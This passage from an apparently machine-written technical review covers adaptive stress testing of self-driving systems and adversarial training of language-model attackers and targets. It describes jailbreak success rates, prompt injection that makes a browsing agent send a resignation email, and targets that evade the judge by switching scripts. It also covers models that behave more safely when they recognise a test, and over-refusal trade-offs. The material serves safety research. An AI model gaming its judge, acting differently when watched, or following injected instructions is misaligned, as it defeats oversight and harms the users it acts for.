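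Likelihood alone didn't ensure that the failures were useful. In the first and third scenarios the pedestrian was to blame, so the collisions didn't suggest any improvement to the car. In the second, the car was at fault because it ignored people until they had stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions the car is responsible for, which would require a formal definition of responsibility.

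Each search in a realistic simulator takes a lot of computation. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) therefore first find a failure in a crude simulator, then use it to guide the search in the realistic one. The searcher starts training near the end of the recorded failure, where it needs only a few more steps to cause a collision, and moves to an earlier starting point each time it succeeds. If it fails from five starting points in a row, the failure was probably a product of the crude simulator, and the tester discards it.

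In the most demanding comparison, the realistic simulator modelled the car's laser scanner. A direct search took 135,000 steps in this simulator to find a failure, while the guided search took 6,330, after 100,000 steps in the crude simulator. In DriveSim, a commercial simulator from Nvidia, a guided search took 4,060 steps and ten hours, or about nine seconds per step. At that speed, the 44,800 steps that the direct search needed in one of the simpler comparisons would take more than four days. However, the car in DriveSim still used the simple driving formula. A guided search may also miss failures that don't occur in the crude simulator.

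### Where the likelihood comes from

AST's ranking of failures is only as accurate as its disturbance model. Suppose a sensor has normally distributed errors, and the car crashes if the sensor misplaces a pedestrian by two standard deviations in the same direction for ten steps. If the errors are independent, the density of this sequence is $e^{-20}$ (about two billionths) times the density of an error-free sequence. If the sensor is out of alignment, one error lasts all ten steps, and the ratio is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. A searcher that assumes independent errors would rank this failure far below others, though it might be among the most common on a real car.

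Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, describe a case where no good model was available. Their searcher controlled the eight vehicles nearest to a self-driving car on a motorway. Each vehicle could move one lane left or right, accelerate, brake or carry on, which gave $5^8 = 390{,}625$ combinations per step. The probability of each combination depends on how drivers react to one another.

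Du and Driggs-Campbell replaced the log-probability in AST's reward with the output of a network trained on human judgements of which moments look dangerous. They compared this with a simple reward based on the distance to the vehicle ahead. In one of two starting situations, the median share of moments in failing runs that were unsafe by a formal standard of safe driving was 21% with the distance reward and 32% with the network. The method finds runs that are more dangerous, but it gives up AST's main advantage because the reward no longer favors likely runs.

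Likelihood is also a poor guide when a real opponent chooses its moves. A model based on ordinary blockers would give a very low probability to a blocker lying on the floor, so AST would favor a more conventional way to stop the runner. But an opponent that knows the trick can use it in every round. This objection doesn't apply to wind or sensor noise, which aren't chosen to cause a crash. A tester who faces both kinds of danger could penalize the searcher for improbable weather and sensor errors, but not for improbable moves by a player who might be hostile.

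### From one failure to all of them

Koren and colleagues argue in their general formulation that the most likely failure provides a bound, because no other failure is more likely. This bounds the probability of each failure path, but not the total probability of failure. If one path has a probability of 0.001 and fifty others have 0.0001 each, the most likely path accounts for only a sixth of the total, and a developer who fixes only that path leaves the other five sixths in place.

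The alternative is to sample failures in proportion to their probability. With $\mathbf{x}$ for a whole sequence of disturbances, the distribution to sample from is

$$p^*(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{failure}) \propto \mathbf{1}[\mathbf{x} \text{ causes a failure}]\; p(\mathbf{x}).$$

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, approximate it with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples in small steps. Their method, DiFS, works as follows:

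1. It draws disturbances from $p(\mathbf{x})$, simulates them, and records how far each run stayed from failure.
2. It trains the network to generate disturbances that lead to a requested distance from failure.
3. It requests distances between the current threshold and failure, and simulates the results.
4. It lowers the threshold so that a set share of the new runs, such as half, fall below it.
5. It retrains the network on the dangerous runs collected so far and returns to step 3, until the threshold reaches failure.

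Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on five problems, including a simulated lunar lander that misses its landing pad about once in 1.8 million runs. Establishing that rate by ordinary simulation took two billion runs and 520 days of computing time. DiFS was limited to 100,000 runs, in which ordinary simulation would find 0.06 failures on average. They report that DiFS matched the true range of failures better than AST and the cross-entropy method did. DiFS doesn't correct its samples for their probability under $p(\mathbf{x})$, so comparisons like this with known failures are the main evidence that it samples failures in the right proportions.

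*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests both methods on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane while noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. Under random noise, the simple driving formula from the academic studies crashed in 40.1% of runs and the commercial planner in none, so successes against the formula are weak evidence of how hard a commercial planner is to break.

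| Method | Test runs | Collisions | Average log-probability | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | none | none |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | 165 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | 115 |

Severity is the squared difference in speed at impact. With zero collisions in 2,000 runs, the collision rate under this noise is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. AST and DiFS also used 1,000 training runs each, so finding their failures took more than the 300 runs that Warner and colleagues suggest.

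AST is supposed to find the most likely failure, but the failures DiFS found were much more likely on average. Run length may explain part of the gap, since a run that takes longer to crash adds up more log-probabilities. If it doesn't explain the whole gap, the AST search had not reached the most likely failure, and its result isn't a bound on the likelihood of the others. The search was also sensitive to its settings. In preliminary tests, it caused collisions in 96% of runs at one learning rate and 3% at others.

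Warner and colleagues found that AST's failures followed similar patterns, while those from DiFS were more varied. But varied failures aren't always useful. Four of DiFS's nine collisions were unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough, and the other five were failures of the planner.

They treat $p(\mathbf{x})$ as the most noise that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring the truck's real sensor noise, and argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. This is a sensible way to test a specification, but it means the log-probabilities don't measure how often the failures would happen on the road. Their argument depends on real errors being no more persistent than the independent errors in the model.

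To estimate how often a system fails, a tester can sample from a more dangerous distribution $q$ and correct for it, as Uesato and colleagues did with the humanoid's starting poses:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}[\mathbf{x} \text{ causes a failure}]\, \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\right].$$

The estimate is unreliable if $q$ rarely produces an important kind of failure, because the few samples of that kind then carry very large weights. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) addresses this by letting $q$ depend on the state at each step. In a test with a balancing pendulum, the method found different kinds of failure, while ordinary sampling found none.

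The correction also requires a formula for $p(\mathbf{x})$, which testers of realistic systems seldom have. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) instead uses a diffusion model to learn the joint distribution of scenarios and outcomes. It then shifts the sampling toward dangerous scenarios through exponential tilting, which multiplies each scenario's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with a chosen measure of danger. A scenario with zero probability under the learned distribution still has zero probability after tilting, so the search may miss a manoeuvre that no driver in the training data made, even if a hostile driver could easily make it.

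## Tests of language models by trained attackers

Most of the game applies to language models with few changes, but failures have to be detected differently. No instrument measures whether a paragraph of text is harmful, the way a flight simulator can measure whether two aircraft came too close. The tester usually has another model judge the text instead, and that model can be wrong.

### The game in text

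The two players are language models that exchange messages. The attacker tries to make the target help with a harmful request, and the target tries to avoid this while still answering harmless requests. The state is the conversation so far, plus any files, web pages or accounts that the target can reach with its tools. A move is a whole message. A third model, the judge, reads the outcome and sets the reward.

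Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, let the players alternate for up to $K$ turns. Leaving out the attacker's strategy instructions, turn $k$ is

$$p_k \sim \pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid g, p_1, r_1, \dots, p_{k-1}, r_{k-1}), \qquad r_k \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid p_1, r_1, \dots, p_{k-1}, r_{k-1}, p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the attacker's message, $r_k$ is the target's reply and $g$ is the attacker's goal. The judge scores every reply from 0 to 1 for how far it fulfils the goal, so the attacker can learn which of its messages worked. The conversation ends early if a score exceeds 0.9.

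The goal appears only in the attacker's half of the formula, so the target has to infer it from the messages. The same messages can come from a criminal or a curious student.

The attacker usually can't see the target's private reasoning, the developer's instructions to it, or everything its tools can reach. Of these, the private reasoning matters least. If the target discards its reasoning after each reply, the reasoning averages out like noise in the target's sensors, and the attacker, which has the transcript, still faces an MDP. But reasoning that the target keeps for later turns is hidden memory, which makes the problem a POMDP.

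Hidden instructions stay the same during a conversation but can differ between products. They resemble the policy that the tournament opponent secretly picks before each match, so a good attacker may use its first messages to find out which instructions it faces. When the model has tools, the attacker also has to guess at things it has never seen, such as the other emails in a user's inbox.

### Attacking a target that stays fixed

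Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained attackers against GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that they kept fixed. Their best attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. With up to five turns, it got harmful replies to 91% of a standard set of requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviour. Before training, the same model with the same instructions succeeded on 60%. The trained attacker also succeeded on 82% to 88.5% of these requests against three models it had not trained against.

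Models whose safety training had been removed were much worse attackers, with success rates of at most 55% on the same requests. They did not refuse to attack, but they had never been trained against a target.

The paper also compares its attacker with SEMA, an earlier method that writes all its messages in advance without seeing any replies. When both started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, SEMA scored lower on HarmBench (84.5%) but higher on a second benchmark (92.5%, against 90% for the attacker that saw replies). These figures show that an attacker can often succeed without seeing replies, but they don't show how much seeing them helps, because the training methods also differ in other ways.

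An attacker with a fixed target tends to find one attack that works and repeat it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, sorted attacks into 35 known tactics. Their attacker used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks on a fixed target, but when the target trained too, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Training the target may therefore encourage variety, but it doesn't ensure it. In the experiments of Bullwinkel and colleagues, attacks became less varied even when the target was learning, and two remedies from other papers didn't solve the problem.

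### Making refusal costly

A target that refuses every request never produces harmful output. Any method that trains the target therefore has to penalize needless refusals, and four recent methods do this in different ways.

Liu and colleagues introduced a self-play method in June 2025 that uses one model as both attacker and target, with different instructions for each role. Half the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker rewrites some of these so that they look dangerous. The target loses reward for refusing a harmless request or answering a harmful one, and the attacker gains what the target loses. The attacker earns a separate reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless.

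Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, train two separate models in turn, for 15 steps each. Before this, the attacker learns from written examples of attacks, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to attack at all. Adding up the paper's reward terms gives the target's total:

| Original request | Target refuses | Target answers safely | Target answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
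| Harmful | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The attacker gets the negative of these numbers, plus or minus 0.5 depending on whether its output has the right format.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the game shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker wins whenever the target does badly, it can win by making the target produce gibberish, which teaches the target little about safety. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker instead wants the target to mistake one kind of request for the other. It earns reward when the target answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, where deflecting means offering safe, related information in place of what the user asked for. Each player also pays for drifting away from its original model. The target maximises

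$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_\nu - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\nu(r \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid p)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from it. The attacker's objective has the same form.

Bullwinkel and colleagues first train the attacker against a fixed target, then train the two models in turns of ten steps each. In this joint training, the target's reward is one minus the attacker's score on harmful requests and a helpfulness score on harmless ones. The helpfulness score rewards relevant and detailed answers, so a polite but empty reply gains little. Starting joint training with an untrained attacker instead raised the rate of successful attacks on all four safety benchmarks, though results varied a lot between runs.

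All four papers trained Qwen2.5-7B as a target and tested it on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful.

| Work | Judge in the test | Successful attacks, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | WildGuard | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Paulus and colleagues | GPT-4o | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% |
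| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3Guard | 70.1% → 19.8% | 99.2% → 96.8% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14B attacker | The benchmark's recommended classifier | 85.9% → 21.2% | 99.2% → 88.8% |

Each method made the target much safer on this benchmark and somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the same untrained model's score varies by 17 percentage points across them. Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless list results for competing methods, copied from the AdvGame paper, alongside their own.

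The loss of usefulness is sometimes much larger than this table suggests. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, another open-weight model, the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. They describe compliance as "slightly decreased", which doesn't fit that result. Wen and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter target dropped from 38.1% to 31.0% on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model.

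Liu and colleagues saw an even larger drop, from 36.9% to 21.0%, when they trained their 14-billion-parameter model on the game alone. Mixing in ordinary examples of helpful answers raised the score to 38.1%. But the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks also rose, from 27% to 37%, so part of the safety gain had depended on the loss of usefulness.

### Whether the attacker needs to keep learning

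Training both models takes more compute than training a target against a fixed attacker or a fixed collection of attacks. Three of the papers tested how much the extra compute helps, and their results differ.

Paulus and colleagues compared their full method with a version whose attacker learned the required format but not how to attack better. The successful-attack rate on WildJailbreak was 16.6% with this attacker and 8.5% with the one that kept learning. Liu and colleagues found a difference in the same direction for their 14-billion-parameter model, with rates of 50.5% using a fixed set of attacks and 37.2% using their original attacker.

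In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, training against a frozen attacker produced a *safer* target than joint training did, with 12.7% of attacks succeeding rather than 19.8%. But the target trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, while the jointly trained one answered 94.5%. It also scored lower on AlpacaEval 2, at 23.5% compared with 33.2%. Their frozen attacker had already learned from examples of attacks, while the one in the AdvGame comparison had not. Perhaps training against a strong attacker that never changes makes the target refuse anything resembling that attacker's style, including harmless requests.

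### What the equilibrium proofs promise

Liu and colleagues prove that in a Nash equilibrium of their zero-sum game, the target responds safely to every prompt. The judge gives −1 to an unsafe response and at least 0 to a safe one, including a refusal. If some prompt always produced an unsafe response, the attacker could send it every time, and the target would always score −1. The target would then do better by refusing every prompt, so the two policies would not be an equilibrium.

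This argument treats each prompt as having one response. Language models usually draw their responses at random, and Wen and colleagues point out that the proof then guarantees only the average reward. Suppose a target answers some prompt well nine times in ten, for a reward of 0.5, and harmfully one time in ten, for a reward of −1. Its average is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35. If the target averages 0 on another prompt, the attacker has no reason to send this one, and the equilibrium doesn't require the target to correct its mistake.

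Wen and colleagues therefore require the target to play a best response to every prompt separately, including prompts the attacker never sends. (Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium.) A best response can include only replies that earn the highest available reward. For any reply $y$ that the target might give to prompt $p$,

$$r(p, y) = \max_{y'} r(p, y') \;\ge\; r(p, \text{refusal}) \;\ge\; 0.$$

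So every possible reply is safe, as far as the judge can tell.

The proof is sound, but it requires the target to have learned a best response to every possible prompt. Training covers a tiny fraction of these, and the proof doesn't limit how badly the target may respond to the rest. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute the equilibrium for a language model, so they approximate it by training the two players in turn.

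In Wen and colleagues' own tests, one automated attack still succeeded on 55% of HarmBench requests after the target was trained, down from 75%. In conversations of several turns, at least one of ten attack plans worked for 85.4% of requests, compared with 94.9% before training. Wen and colleagues also played attackers and targets from different stages of training against each other, and they interpret the levelling-off of the results as an equilibrium. The levelling-off shows that these two players had stopped gaining on each other, but a new attacker might still beat the target, just as the repaired runner learned to cope with its old blocker and then lost to a new one.

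The hidden goal causes another difficulty because, in Wen and colleagues' reward table, the right reply depends on whether the original request was harmful, but the target sees only the attacker's rewritten version. Let $q$ be the chance that a given prompt began as a harmful request, and suppose the target could answer it safely. Refusing scores $0.5 + q$ on average and answering scores $1.5 - q$, so the target should refuse if $q$ is above one half. Since $q$ depends on how the attacker rewrites requests, the prompt alone doesn't determine the best response, as the theorem assumes it does. The safety guarantee still holds, because every safe reply in the table scores at least 0.5 and every harmful one scores below zero. But the attacker can still change how often the best target refuses harmless requests.

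Paulus and colleagues have the same problem when they argue that the target's optimal policy doesn't depend on the attacker, because they write that policy as a function of the original request and its category, neither of which the target sees. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by having the judge classify the rewritten prompt, which the target can read.

Liu and colleagues' training also includes rewards outside the zero-sum game, such as one for following a format. They treat these rewards as constraints on the players' actions and say that the theorem applies unchanged. One constraint forbids refusing harmless requests, which rules out the refuse-everything policy that the proof relies on. The proof can be repaired by using a policy that refuses only harmful requests and answers the others safely. Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee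 that training will reach one.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a target gives 10 harmful replies in 10,000 conversations. A judge recognises 9 of them but also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless replies, which is about 100. The tester gets a list of about 109 reported failures, of which only 9 are real. As the target improves, false reports make up a larger share of the list, even if the judge stays the same.

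A trained attacker makes the judge's errors a bigger problem, because it earns the same reward for a false failure as for a real one. If false failures are easier to produce, the attacker will learn to produce them, and the 1% error rate measured on ordinary conversations will no longer apply. A target that trains against this attacker then learns to avoid harmless replies that the judge labels harmful. Wen and colleagues count replies that their judge labels "controversial" as harmful, a cautious choice that also makes false failures more likely.

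Judges can also miss real failures, and the target can gain reward by exploiting this. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the target no reward if it switched to another script when the request was in English, because switching was an easy way to evade the scorer. In long conversations, the attacker often began to answer the harmful request itself instead of getting the target to answer it, so they also set one of the attacker's rewards to zero when this happened.

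Paulus and colleagues reduce the problem by asking the judge which of two replies is better, instead of asking for a score. They argue that scores are hard to keep consistent across contexts. With a judge that scored each reply separately, 30.8% of attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded, compared with 8.5% with the pairwise judge. The rewards during training had looked better with the scoring judge, as one would expect if the models were learning to raise their scores without getting better at resisting attacks.

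Two tests by Wen and colleagues suggest how much the choice of judge can affect results. In one, the judge was Qwen3Guard, which had also been used in training. It classified the 7-billion-parameter target's replies as harmful for 25% of 320 unrevised HarmBench requests before training and 1.9% afterwards. In the other, GPT-4o judged replies to unrevised HarmBench requests, and the rate fell only from 25.6% to 13.4%. The tests may also differ in other settings, but the two judges gave nearly the same rate for the untrained model and very different rates for the model trained on Qwen3Guard's verdicts.

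Liu and colleagues have better evidence that their gains don't depend on a single judge. They trained one target with Qwen3Guard's verdicts and another with WildGuard's. When tested with WildGuard, the first did slightly better on most safety measures than the second. A tester can likewise rescore any attacker's successes with a judge that played no part in training, and have people read a sample.

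### Several agents at once

*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to systems in which several language models work on a task together. The extended game is a partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent acts on its own observations. If $R_\nu$ is the total reward of all the targets in an episode and $R_\alpha$ is that of all the attackers, the targets try to maximise the expected value of $R_\nu - R_\alpha$, and the attackers try to minimise it.

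The way a system passes messages determines what each agent sees. In a chain of three agents, each sees only the previous agent's message. In a tree, two agents exchange messages and a third summarises them. In a complete network, every agent can message every other.

The targets also solve mathematics problems during training, and they receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A target that refused everything would therefore lose the task reward. Safety counts twice as much as the task in the first half of training and half as much in the second.

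The method judges each agent by its reward minus the average reward of its side in that episode. All the attackers earn the same reward for making the system fail, so the formula as written cancels that reward and leaves only their reward for correct formatting. The attackers did change during training, so the software presumably calculates the average differently.

Pan and colleagues then inserted harmful content into users' instructions while three 7-billion-parameter agents worked on programming problems.

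| Layout | Harmful final output, before → after | Agents that behaved unsafely at some point, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 22.3% → 6.9% | 28.5% → 6.3% |
| Tree | 29.1% → 5.1% | 29.0% → 9.9% |
| Complete network | 34.9% → 14.9% | 60.9% → 40.5% |

In the complete network, the final output was harmful in only 15% of cases, but 40% of the agents behaved unsafely at some point. A tester who reads only the final output would miss most of this unsafe behavior. That may be acceptable if the agents only write text, but an agent with tools can do damage before the others correct it.

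### An attacker for a browsing agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a trained attacker that the company uses on its own agent, which reads web pages and acts in the user's browser. The danger is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in a page or an email and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a malicious email and sends the user's resignation instead.

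OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the target on it and returns the target's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft and repeats this several times. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the target's full reasoning, and says this gives its own attacker an advantage over theirs.

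This is grey-box access with an unusually informative output, since the attacker can read the target's reasoning but not its weights or activations. The football attackers that saw their target's internal signals learned much faster than those that didn't, and reading the target's reasoning could help in the same way. When a draft fails, the reasoning may show whether the target rejected the instructions or never read them, which the attacker couldn't learn from a pass-or-fail result.

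OpenAI reports that the attacker led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps and found strategies that its human testers had not. The company trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all users. Outsiders would need privileged access to run this kind of search, but they could use an attack it found without that access, because the attack is only text. OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the update, so its account is evidence that the attacker finds real failures, but not that the agent is now hard to attack. The company considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

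### Targets that recognise a test

The simulator is useful only if the target behaves there as it would in a real browser. A language model's input may contain signs of a test, such as an inbox with only three emails in it, and its behaviour can depend on them. Let $h$ be the transcript and $c$ these signs. The target's policy is then $\pi_\nu(r \mid h, c)$, and an attacker that trains only in tests learns the transition rule

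$$T_\alpha^{\text{test}}(h' \mid h, p) \quad \text{and not} \quad T_\alpha^{\text{use}}(h' \mid h, p).$$

The target has the same weights in the test and in use, but its probabilities of giving particular responses to the same messages differ. The reduction to a one-player problem requires these probabilities to be the same, so it doesn't apply here.

Suppose a target recognises 90% of tests and never fails in those, but fails in 5% of all other conversations. The tester measures a failure rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in use. More tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in this estimate but not its bias.

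A trained attacker can learn to avoid some of the signs that a conversation is simulated. It earns reward only when the target fails, so if the target fails only in conversations that seem real, training pushes the attacker towards realistic messages. The attacker can't remove signs that come from elsewhere, such as the simulator's web pages. And if the target trains in the same simulator, it may learn to be careful only there.

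These experiments give some evidence that a model's behaviour depends on what it takes the task to be. Liu and colleagues use the same weights to attack under one set of instructions and defend under another. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that safety-trained reasoning models, when told to attack, often recognised the task as adversarial and held back. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded on almost none of the requests at first and on 71% to 79% after training, which included a reward for committing to the task in its reasoning. This result doesn't show how often targets recognise tests, because these models were attackers and the change came from training as well as from overcoming their reluctance. But it makes a low failure rate harder to interpret when the target may have recognised the test.

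A developer can check for this problem by replaying recorded conversations from real use, with users' permission, and comparing the target's replies with those it gives to similar requests in the simulator. If the target is noticeably more cautious in the simulator, the tester should make the simulator more realistic before training another attacker in it.
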